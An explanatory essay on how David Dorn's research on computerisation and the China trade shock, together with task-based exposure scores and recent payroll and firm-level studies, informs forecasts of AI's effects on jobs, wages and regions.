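# David Dorn's work as a template for forecasting AI's effects on the labour market

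## Dorn's research and what he has said about AI

David Dorn is a Swiss economist at the University of Zurich who studies how technology and international trade change the work people do and what they earn. He and his co-authors measured how American workers fared when computers took over clerical and factory work, and when Chinese factories began to undercut American ones. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and commentators have gone back to those studies for hints about how artificial intelligence will affect jobs. Most forecasts that draw on Dorn's work are other people's. His own known remarks on AI are limited to a few interviews, a panel discussion and some lines in essays.

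Dorn studied at the University of St. Gallen and has been a professor in Zurich since 2014, according to the Swiss magazine Weltwoche (2016). Earlier he held a tenured post at CEMFI in Madrid, and RFBerlin's *About David Dorn* also lists visiting posts at Harvard, Berkeley and the National University of Singapore. In 2023 he won the Gossen Prize, an award for economists under 45 in the German-speaking countries. His main co-authors are David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Gordon Hanson, an economist now at Harvard.

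Dorn's research follows three lines. With Autor, he found that computers mostly replaced people in routine work, which reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. With Autor and Hanson, he found that a surge of Chinese imports, the "China shock", did lasting harm to some American workers and towns. He has also studied "superstar firms", highly productive companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales. UBS Center's *Prof. David Dorn*, a summary of his research, links their rise to the shrinking share of national income that goes to workers.

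### How to measure a shock by comparing places

A country experiences the arrival of computers or Chinese imports only once, and nobody can observe the same country without it. To address this, Dorn and his co-authors divided the United States into several hundred local labour markets called commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Some zones were heavily exposed to computers or Chinese imports and others barely exposed, so the researchers could compare them.

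They began with what people in each place did for a living before the shock. For computers, that meant looking at tasks. A task is a unit of work activity, such as filing an invoice or calming an angry customer, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may be able to do. A zone full of clerks and assembly workers had many people doing work that a computer could take over. For imports, the researchers looked at industries instead, and the calculation runs roughly like this:

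exposure of a place = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs at the start × the national growth in competing imports per worker in that industry)

Exposure measures how far a place, occupation, industry or firm could be affected, not how many jobs it lost. To find out whether exposed places did worse, the researchers compared employment and wages in more and less exposed zones over the following years.

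The starting date matters because a town whose furniture factories have already closed has hardly any furniture workers left, so a researcher who measured its job mix at that point would classify it as not exposed. Dorn (2025) writes in *Globalization, automation, and the future of work* that half of all jobs in Martinsville, in southern Virginia, were in furniture production in 1990, and that the industry's collapse over the next two decades left the population with much lower employment and earnings. Other economists use the same method. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes how Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots by combining each industry's advances in robotics with local employment in that industry.

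Two invented towns, Alder and Birch, illustrate the method. Each has 10,000 workers. Furniture makers are 40% of the workforce in Alder and 5% in Birch, and no other industry in either town faces foreign competition. Chinese furniture imports then grow by $20,000 for every furniture worker in the country. Alder's exposure is 0.40 × $20,000, or $8,000 per worker, and Birch's is $1,000. Ten years later, employment has fallen by 6% in Alder and risen by 1% in Birch. The $7,000 difference in exposure corresponds to a 7-percentage-point difference in employment growth, or one point less growth for each extra $1,000. A real study estimates the same kind of relationship across hundreds of zones and adjusts for other differences between them.

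The slope is a relative effect, measuring how much worse Alder did than Birch. Using it to calculate total job losses requires assuming that imports did nothing to employment in a town with no exposure, which the comparison cannot test. Under that assumption, Alder, with $8,000 of exposure, lost 8% of its jobs to imports and Birch lost 1%, which makes 900 jobs in all. But imports can also affect both towns regardless of their exposure. Cheap furniture leaves households everywhere with more money for restaurants and haircuts. A slump in demand, or a change in interest rates or taxes in response to the shock, would also reach both towns. Any effect that changes employment in Alder and Birch by the same amount drops out when the researcher subtracts one town's change from the other's.

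| Effect of imports common to both towns | Growth both towns would have had without imports | Observed growth (Alder, Birch) | True change in jobs due to imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2% | −6%, +1% | −900 |
| +3% | −1% | −6%, +1% | −300 |
| −3% | +5% | −6%, +1% | −1,500 |

The observed data and the slope are the same in all three rows. A common boost of 4.5% would reduce the national loss to zero, but Alder would still be just as far behind Birch.

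This worry is plausible in the case of trade. Dorn writes that consumers in all regions enjoy cheaper imported goods, while a smaller group of workers in import-competing industries bears the job losses. So a regional comparison picks up the losses well but mostly misses the gains.

The comparison is also less clear if people move. If many of Alder's furniture workers had left for Birch, Birch would no longer show what a lightly exposed town looks like. In the American case, most factory workers who lost their jobs stayed in declining regions even after most of the work had gone. Dorn called this one of the surprising results of his research in an undated University of Zurich interview, *Digitalization in the Labor Market and the Consequences for Society*. Staying was grim for the workers, but it makes the estimates easier to trust.

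This also applies to AI. Comparing cities can show that employment fell in those most exposed to AI, relative to the rest. To estimate how many jobs were lost nationwide, researchers also need to get the effect common to all cities from another source, usually an economic model with its own assumptions.

### Dorn's statements on AI, 2015 to 2025

Long before chatbots were widely used, Dorn (2015) argued in *The Rise of the Machines*, an essay for general readers, that fears of mass unemployment were probably exaggerated. Decades of rapid automation had not raised unemployment dramatically, because employment moved into sectors where technology advanced more slowly and into new ones that technology created.

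Dorn explains most clearly why AI differs from earlier computing in the undated University of Zurich interview, apparently from before generative AI. In ordinary automation, a programmer has to specify what the machine should do in every situation. Since nobody can foresee every situation, this limits computers to fairly predictable work. Machine learning removes this requirement because the computer works out the best course of action from a large amount of data. This difference matters for anyone applying Dorn's research on computers to AI, because the need for explicit rules made routine jobs the vulnerable ones.

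Dorn thought a machine trained on the past could not come up with a truly novel idea and would struggle with fundamentally new situations, which also arise in less skilled jobs that deal with individual customers. His claim about novel ideas now looks wrong, since AI models produce original research. He also thought that technological change had slowed since the 1970s, and that a major breakthrough would be welcome because it would create more wealth to help people on stagnating incomes.

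Dorn's fullest comments on present-day AI appeared in 2024 in Stöcklin's *Less Inequality with AI*, an article in the university's magazine. McKinsey expected AI to hit university graduates especially hard, and Accenture claimed that it affects almost half of all hours worked in Switzerland. Dorn replied that the consultancies overestimate the change and leave out the future occupations that AI will make possible. Accenture's figure also measures exposure, so even if it is right, it does not mean that half of Swiss workers are surplus.

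Dorn's broader objection was that fear of mass unemployment assumes a fixed amount of work to be split between humans and machines, an assumption economists call the lump of labour fallacy. In practice, new technology also creates new fields of work. Dorn gave the example of the digital information systems that developed across many occupations.

This is a good argument against jumping from "machines can do half of today's work" to "half of today's workers will have nothing to do". It is a weaker reason for confidence about AI, because it does not show how much new work will appear, how soon, or whether people will do it. Ordinary computers could not do most of the new jobs that computerization created, but a machine that learns from examples might well do some of the new jobs too.

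In November 2024 Dorn discussed the same questions with the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein on a university panel, which Stöcklin (2024) reported in *We will not be redundant*. Bernstein thought a revolution in work was under way. "I don't see a revolution," said Dorn, who saw no sign of large-scale job losses. They agreed that AI had no prospect of replacing entire occupations. Dorn expected it to support people in single tasks, such as drafting texts, making illustrations or programming. He considered it an open question whether higher productivity would eventually eliminate jobs, including those of highly qualified specialists, and thought the answer depended on the field.

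Dorn gave pharmaceutical research as an example of a field where AI might increase employment instead. If AI helps researchers find more promising active ingredients, companies may expand the research, because many diseases still need new drugs. Employment grows only when output rises by a larger factor than output per worker. In a hypothetical company, 100 researchers find 10 good compounds a year, and AI then doubles what each researcher can find. The company now needs only 50 researchers to find 10 compounds, or all 100 to find 20. If the lower cost per compound makes it worthwhile to pursue 30, the company needs 150 researchers.

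So the example depends on a large unmet demand for the product. That is plausible for drugs but less so for bookkeeping, where each client needs one set of accounts a year, no matter how cheap they become.

Dorn said in both 2024 articles that there were too few labour-market data to determine what effects AI would have. Some data have since become available. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure exposure to AI, describes work by Dominski and Lee, who let their scores change over time and link them to the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment. Older scores only showed which work looked susceptible to AI, while Dominski and Lee's results are among the first evidence that exposure predicts labour-market outcomes.

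There is not much from Dorn about AI after 2024. His June 2025 essay on globalization and automation mentions AI once in passing, as a reason people worry about their jobs. In November 2025 he reposted a quotation from his comments to the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger: "I'm convinced that AI will not lead to mass unemployment." He added that some occupations might lose relevance, but new fields would emerge, as in earlier technological revolutions.

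Dorn's word "convinced" is consistent with his statement a year earlier that the data were missing if we separate the total number of jobs from the question of who wins and who loses. He has held the same view on the total since 2015, based on the history of earlier technologies. In 2024 he left open which workers would gain. The November 2025 comment is his latest known statement on AI, so all his published views predate the AI agents of late 2026, which carry out long assignments with little help. His remark about support in single tasks fairly described the chatbots of 2024, but it was not a judgement of the newer systems.

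### Autor's hope for mid-skilled work, and Dorn's caution

Autor has written far more about AI than Dorn has, and he is more hopeful about who might gain. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) starts from expertise, by which he means the knowledge needed to do a particular task. Expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the controllers' median salary in 2022 was $132,250 and the guards' was $33,380, because very few people can do the controllers' job.

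Autor argues that computers raised the value of elite expertise and lowered the value of mid-level expertise. They made information easier to get, which helped doctors, lawyers and managers, who use it to make decisions. They also did rule-based work better and more cheaply than clerks and production workers, many of whom ended up competing for low-paid service jobs.

Autor thinks AI could reverse this. It can learn from examples the kind of judgement that nobody has managed to write down as rules, so it could guide people with some training through decisions now reserved for elite professionals. A nurse, for example, might do some work that only doctors do today. That would raise the pay of workers without university degrees and weaken the professionals' monopoly. Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", though people who cite him can easily omit that qualification.

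This outcome depends on two conditions. First, AI must raise the abilities of people with moderate training without making that training unnecessary. If anyone could do the nurse's new job with an AI's help, the skill would no longer be scarce, and by Autor's reasoning the premium would vanish. He concedes that something like this happened to taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value because of navigation systems. Second, a person must still make the decisions. Autor expected AI mainly to advise and coach decision-makers, and an agent that does the whole job leaves less higher-level work for the nurse to take on.

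Stöcklin reported that Dorn found his colleague's scenarios plausible for some occupational fields but was more cautious. With no labour-market data to go on, Dorn regarded the long-term outcome as open. For the near future, he expected existing trends to continue, with further automation of certain functions in services and production. He shares part of Autor's premise, having said on the November 2024 panel that training by AI helps inexperienced workers gain experience faster. He did not claim that this would raise pay in the middle of the wage distribution, and it need not do so.

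Autor has kept working on AI since then, without Dorn. The publication list at MIT Economics includes a December 2025 paper on how AI could reshape the value of expertise and a January 2026 paper on automation and wages. It also includes a 2025 handbook chapter, co-written with Dorn, on how places and people adjusted to globalization. In January 2026 Autor gave an interview on how an AI job shock would differ from the China shock, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some economists, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, now liken the rise of AI to the China shock. Dorn does not make this comparison in any of the statements described here.

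## Forecasts from the task content of occupations

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs begin by breaking occupations into tasks and asking which of them a machine could do, a method labour economists used long before ChatGPT. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) used it to explain how computers affected American workers between 1980 and 2005. Forecasters have since applied the method to AI, but without the 25 years of outcomes that Autor and Dorn could use to check their task-based score.

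### Routine work and the shrinking middle

Autor and Dorn took their raw material from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government handbook that rates what each job demands. For every occupation they extracted three numbers: how much routine work it involves (keeping to exact standards, precise finger work), how much manual work (coordinating eyes, hands and feet) and how much abstract work (planning, managing, mathematics). They combined them like this:

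routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

An occupation scores high if it has a lot of rule-following work and little manual or abstract work. In an example with invented ratings out of 10, a payroll clerk with 8 for routine work and 2 each for manual and abstract work scores ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2, or about 0.7. A bus driver with 2 for routine, 4 for manual and 1 for abstract work scores about −0.7. A manager with 2 for routine, 1 for manual and 8 for abstract work scores about −1.4. Drivers and managers do very different work, but no programmer in 1980 could have written down the rules for either job.

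Autor and Dorn classified the top-scoring occupations, which together made up a third of US employment in 1980, as routine. They then calculated each commuting zone's routine share, the fraction of its workers in those occupations, and compared zones with high and low shares.

In their model, computers replace routine workers in the production of goods and make abstract workers more productive. Computers neither replace the manual workers who clean, care and serve food nor make them more productive. As computers get cheaper, people without a degree move out of routine jobs and into these services. Service wages would fall if households were happy to buy ever more cheap goods in place of haircuts and restaurant meals. If households want some of both, they spend part of the money they save from cheaper goods on services, and service wages hold up.

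The model predicts that places that start out with more routine work will adopt more computers, shift more of their less educated workers into service jobs, have faster wage growth at the top and bottom than in the middle, and attract more highly skilled workers. Autor and Dorn found all four patterns in the data. Nationally, among people with at most a high-school education, the share of working hours in service occupations rose from 12.9% in 1980 to 19.8% in 2005. Real hourly pay in those jobs rose by about 11% for the same group, more than in other low-skill work. Displaced clerks and machinists moving into cleaning jobs would by themselves have pushed wages down, so the rise in pay suggests that demand for service work also grew.

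Economists call the overall pattern job polarization: employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations while middle-paid ones shrink.

### Scoring occupations for AI

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built an AI score that many later studies use or adapt. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They dropped the question of whether work follows rules and asked about time instead. Could a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, with no loss of quality? Each task got one of three labels:

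- **Not exposed:** the model does not save that much time. Cleaning and repairing factory equipment is an example.
- **Directly exposed:** the model alone is enough, as in translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- **Exposed with added software:** somebody would first have to build a tool around the model, for instance to help two parties negotiate a contract.

The task descriptions, more than 19,000 of them, came from O*NET, the database that replaced the handbook Autor and Dorn had used. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, labelled the tasks separately.

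An occupation's score comes from the labels on its tasks. For public relations specialists, for example, the human ratings are consistent with 18 equally weighted tasks, of which 12 are directly exposed, 5 are exposed with added software and 1 is not exposed.

| How added software counts | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 ÷ 18 | 66.7% |
| Half | (12 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 18 | 80.6% |
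| In full | (12 + 5) ÷ 18 | 94.4% |

A task counts as exposed if AI can cut the time it takes by at least half, even if a person still has to do the rest. An exposure of 80.6% therefore does not mean that AI can do four-fifths of the job.

The estimates differ widely between these versions. By the human ratings, only 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone. If added software counts in full, up to 49% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. Any single figure from this research therefore depends on how much weight is given to software that mostly did not exist in 2023.

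By either measure, exposure looks very different from routine task intensity. The next table gives average human-rated exposure by the education an occupation usually requires, counting tasks that need added software at half weight.

| Education usually required | Median income | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | $31,900 | 10% |
| High school | $45,470 | 20% |
| Vocational award, no degree | $48,315 | 19% |
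| Some college, no degree | $40,970 | 39% |
| Associate's degree | $60,360 | 31% |
| Bachelor's degree | $78,375 | 47% |
| Master's degree | $79,605 | 46% |
| Doctoral or professional degree | $82,420 | 41% |

Computers took over codifiable work in the middle of the pay scale. AI exposure is highest in well-paid occupations that require a degree. Abstract work lowers an occupation's routine task intensity, but it offers little protection from a model that can write, program and analyse.

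AI exposure still partly follows the pattern of earlier automation, though. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with older ones, occupations heavy in routine office work tended to have higher AI exposure, while those heavy in routine manual work had lower exposure. Bookkeepers, who were already exposed to earlier automation, are therefore exposed again. Assembly workers, whom earlier automation typically displaced, are much less exposed to LLMs, and stonemasons and dishwashers had no exposed tasks.

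Human raters and GPT-4 gave 80.8% of tasks the same label when judging whether the model alone would be enough. But both rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22, and it rose to 0.65 when added software counted in full. The raters agreed fairly well about what AI might eventually help with, but much less about what it could already do.

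Records of actual AI use have not settled the matter either. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of workers with three studies that sorted chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot into tasks. The correlation between any two of the four measures was below 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the programs that sort chats usually have no information about the user's occupation, so they assign generic labels. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers.

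The 2023 scores are also outdated. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in up to 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so they do not represent all office work. Still, chatbots now routinely look up recent facts online, which the rubric counted as "added software".

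Updating the labels would fix only part of the problem. A task counts as exposed whether AI speeds it up by half or an AI agent finishes it alone, so the score stays the same as AI moves from helping workers to replacing them.

### Why a high score can mean more jobs or fewer

Eloundou's team deliberately left open whether exposure helps or harms workers. One reason is that, as in Dorn's example of drug research, a cheaper product may sell so much better that employers need more people. Another is that tasks cannot always be separated cleanly. A nurse taking a patient's blood pressure may notice that the patient is confused, and would lose that chance if a machine took the reading. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if splitting jobs into tasks misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

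A third reason is that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did largely routine work 40 years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has grown by 175%. A score based on how routine the work was would have predicted similar outcomes for both occupations.

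They attribute this to changes in the expertise each job required. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easy part of the job, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid more. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and price calculations, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do, so employment rose and pay fell.

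The inventory clerks are an imperfect example, because online shopping created huge demand for warehouse workers over the same period. But Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, judging how expert each task was by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, while its employment tended to fall. In their account, losing tasks also reduces both employment and pay, which can reinforce or offset the effect of expertise.

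Exposure is a poor guide to who needs help, because exposed workers might get a raise, keep a job that now pays less, or lose their job because the remaining work is too hard.

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) tried to forecast how AI will affect wages. In their model, AI can make people faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. They used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect wages, and several LLMs to rate what AI could do to each task. In their forecast, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28% and lowers the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages by 24%.

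Almost all of the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were previously out of reach. This is close to Autor's hope for the middle class, and it likewise depends on employers still hiring people to do the simplified tasks. Less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt add an adoption cost to reflect this, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The model still forecasts less inequality, with the wage ratio falling by 15%.

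### What has happened to exposed workers so far

There is good evidence from inside firms about AI before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI systems at each firm, worked out what the systems did, and matched this to the tasks of the firm's other workers. Their measure of exposure therefore depends on the AI each employer adopted.

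Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms could mislead. To address this, the paper used the supply of AI graduates from the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities produced more AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for the firm for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

They found that employment in an occupation depended on how concentrated AI exposure was in particular tasks, as well as on the average exposure across tasks. For example, two jobs might each have ten tasks. In one, AI does a fifth of every task. In the other, it does two tasks completely and none of the other eight. Average exposure is 20% in both, but the second worker can drop two tasks and spend the time on the rest. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment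 by about 14.5% over five years, while a similar rise in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%.

Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and they employed many of the most exposed workers. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones. Once Hampole and colleagues accounted for the growth of the adopting firms, those well-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. But the share of business, financial and engineering occupations fell by nearly 2% over five years. The share of food preparation also fell, although hardly any of its tasks were exposed, because its employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

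This is the best evidence here that AI can replace people in particular tasks without reducing overall employment in the exposed occupations. But it largely concerns the prediction and classification systems of the 2010s. If a model can do most of a junior analyst's tasks, the analyst has fewer other tasks to move to, and the offsetting effect of concentrated exposure would be weaker.

The evidence on generative AI is more contested, mainly over its effects on young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) combined exposure scores with records from the payroll company ADP. In the first version of the paper, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. They found little such difference among older workers.

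A review published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the overall evidence as inconclusive and contrasts this result with three other studies. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues found similar results.

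The household survey is less of a contradiction than it seems, because it classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job does not count towards any occupation's unemployment, so exposed occupations could have low unemployment while hiring fewer beginners. The timing is a stronger objection to blaming AI, at least for the start of the decline.

For comparison, Autor and Dorn (2009) argued in *This Job Is "Getting Old"* that occupations usually grow by hiring young people and shrink by no longer hiring them. Older workers tend to stay because their skills and seniority tie them to the occupation, so the average age in a shrinking occupation rises. They confirmed this pattern and used it to trace how middle-skill jobs declined between 1980 and 2005.

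A cut in hiring can sharply reduce the number of young workers in an occupation even if nobody loses a job. Suppose an occupation has 2,000 workers, of whom 200 are aged 22 to 25. Each year it hires 50 people aged 22, and 50 older workers retire. If employers halve their hiring for two years, the group aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, to 150. The number of older workers does not change, so total employment falls by only 2.5%.

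So the payroll pattern is what we should expect early in an occupation's decline. Employment can also fall sharply among the young without falling sharply overall, at least at first. In November 2026 Axios reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found the same mechanism on a national scale. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, and the researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They named AI as a possible cause.

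A fall in hiring is not enough to show that AI caused it, because firms also stop recruiting when credit is expensive or when they hired too many people during the pandemic. The evidence that AI is responsible would be stronger if hiring had fallen most where AI does the work that beginners used to do, and if it stayed low after interest rates came down.

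## The China shock as a guide to displacement by AI

Exposure scores help forecasters identify the workers whom AI might displace, but not predict what happens to them next. For that, many turn to the China shock, whose effects Dorn and his co-authors have traced over two decades.

### What happened to places and workers

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared commuting zones that made the same products as China with zones that did not. US imports of a product can also rise because Americans want more of it, and that demand helps local factories too. To remove this effect, they predicted each industry's imports from the growth of Chinese sales to other rich countries.

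Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure lost 4.5% more of its manufacturing jobs than a zone at the 25th. Its employment rate fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points and its average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8%. Disability payments per resident also rose in affected zones, and the increase in dollars was more than thirty times the increase in payments from the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to trade. Most people who start receiving disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die.

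Economists had expected laid-off workers to move away or find other work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) tested this again in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, using data up to 2019. The growth in Chinese imports had levelled off around 2010, yet exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes nine years later. A lower overall employment rate accounted for 86% of the loss in factory work, so other employers had replaced few of the lost jobs. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Zones with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst.

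*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then followed individual workers as well as places. By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it, according to *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), NBER's summary of the paper. But former factory workers rarely got the new jobs. Their moves into other sectors offset only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment. Most of the new workers were young adults who had been below working age when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, or immigrants in their first American job. The new jobs also paid less, with 62% of net job growth in the lowest-paid third of the earnings distribution. The original workers mostly stayed in these zones and did not fully recover their earnings.

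The exposed towns regained their number of jobs, but not the share of residents who had one, and the people who had lost out mostly did not recover. If AI followed the same course, a city could regain its old job total while its displaced accountants never found comparable work. The outcome could also be worse, because the towns recovered when employers hired beginners, and the payroll data on AI suggest that beginners in exposed occupations are the first to lose out.

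Low-paid workers lost the most from the China shock. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, summarises the results of Dorn and Levell's *Labour market impacts of the China shock* (2024). Over 16 years, low-paid manufacturing workers in highly exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers in less exposed ones. Middle earners lost much less, and the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Better-paid workers left early, while low-paid workers tended to stay until the mass layoffs.

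### How large the shock was

The 2013 paper attributed a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Press accounts often give a much larger share. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, writes that China accounted for 59.3% of manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019, "about 4 million jobs".

The percentage is roughly right. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a Stanford research brief, credits it to the 2021 paper, whose own headline figure is 55%, a midpoint between estimates from different data sources. The 55% refers to manufacturing employment as a share of the population. The 4 million would mislead readers who take it as the number of jobs lost because of China, since total US factory employment fell by about that much over the period. Applying 55% to it gives 2.2 million, and EIG puts the usual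 range of estimates at 1 to 2 million.

Some critics think even the original estimates are too high. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that later studies found problems in the analyses and that fixing them tends to cut the effect by more than half. One problem is that the 2013 paper pools the 1990s with the years after 2000, when most of the surge took place. AEI also objects that a 2016 follow-up gave little justification for changing the measure of import competition, a change that almost tripled the differences between zones.

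These are good reasons not to base a forecast about AI on the size of the China shock. The slow recovery of displaced workers is more useful to a forecaster, and that finding holds whether imports destroyed one million jobs or two.

### Imports and computers compared

AI is a technology, so Dorn's results on computers might be a better guide than those on trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the two for 1990 to 2007 in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of workers in routine occupations, and found almost no correlation between them. Imports hit places that made furniture, toys and clothes, many in southern states such as Tennessee and Mississippi. Routine work was common around the Great Lakes, but also in the offices of New York and Chicago.

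The table below scales their estimates to show how a zone at the 75th percentile of each kind of exposure fared relative to one at the 25th. The figures are changes per decade, in percentage points of the working-age population.

| Type of job | More import exposure | More routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial, professional and technical | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Production, clerical and sales | −0.5 | −1.3 |
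| Craft, farm and service | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| All jobs | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Imports reduced employment in all types of occupation, because when a furniture factory closes, its accountants and managers lose their jobs too. Only about half of the lost manufacturing jobs were in production. But in areas where many jobs were routine, the losses were all in routine occupations, and Autor and colleagues concluded that computers had changed the mix of jobs without a net decline in employment.

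The bottom row shows that this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The estimated total loss for routine-heavy zones is almost as large as the one for imports, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or more than two points. (The estimate shrank to −0.2 when they left imports out of the calculation.) They therefore did not detect a net loss overall, but they did not rule one out either. Among women, they detected a net loss of 1.8 points per decade. Gains in professional and managerial jobs accompanied men's losses in routine work, but not women's.

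Autor expects AI to behave more like computers than like imports. In an interview with Nathan Gardels of Noema magazine, he gives three reasons:

- **Place:** Chinese imports hit particular towns, while AI's effects will spread across the country. Millions of clerical jobs have already gone without anyone speaking of a clerical shock, Autor says, because "there is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear".
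- **Scope:** imports wiped out whole industries at once, while AI will change or remove particular functions within them.
- **Effect on firms:** imports forced down the prices that American firms could charge, while AI lets firms produce more with less. Employers will welcome it even if their workers do not.

The third reason matters most. A firm that loses its customers has to shrink, but one whose costs fall may sell enough extra to keep its staff, as in Dorn's example of drug research. But a translation agency whose clients switch to a cheap AI service is in much the same position as a furniture maker that was losing customers to Chinese imports in 1999.

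Autor's clerical example is also less reassuring than it looks. Nobody called the decline in clerical work a shock, but it made up a large part of the routine employment that women lost without a matching gain elsewhere. Growth in professional and managerial jobs, which are now among those most exposed to AI, helped offset men's losses. If AI also does much of that work, the pattern of the computer era could produce a net loss of jobs this time.

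### Gains for the country, losses for some

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, accepts the comparison between AI and the China shock and finds it encouraging. As Rogelberg reports, Slok argues that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, that the manufacturers' real output rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024, and that national unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization. Slok expects AI to create more than enough opportunities to replace the jobs lost today. He cites radiology, where AI has automated parts of the work while the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade.

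The China papers support part of this. Economic models estimate that the US gained overall from trade with China, but Autor and colleagues describe the gain as small in their 2021 paper. According to the Stanford brief, 6.3% of Americans ended up with lower real incomes even after counting cheaper goods. So most people broke even or gained slightly, while a minority lost a great deal. Slok could be right about the national total, but that would not help a 50-year-old claims adjuster who lost work to AI. The rise in factory output is also weak evidence about jobs, since manufacturing employment fell over the same period.

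Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University, worries about that minority and expects it to live in different places this time. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) describes his index of 784 occupations, which rates 9.3 million American jobs as vulnerable to AI. Chakravorti forecasts that a "Wired Belt" of 14 knowledge-heavy metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Boston, Seattle and Raleigh-Durham, will suffer 3.6 times the job loss and more than five times the income loss of traditional manufacturing areas.

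### Why EIG draws a flatter map

EIG reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to measure how many tasks AI could do in each commuting zone. The ten most exposed zones are only 1.2 times as exposed to AI as the average zone. For the China shock, the ratio was 5.8.

If job losses are proportional to exposure and the average zone loses 1% of its jobs, the ten zones most exposed to China would lose 5.8% and the ten most exposed to AI would lose 1.2%. In a zone with 100,000 workers, that is 5,800 jobs against 1,200. Local employers can probably absorb the smaller loss without much trouble.

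But the ratio doesn't show how large the average loss will be, and evenly spread losses are good news only if the total is small. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs in the average zone, the ten zones most exposed to AI would lose 6%, slightly more than the worst-hit places in the China example, and everywhere else would lose nearly as much.

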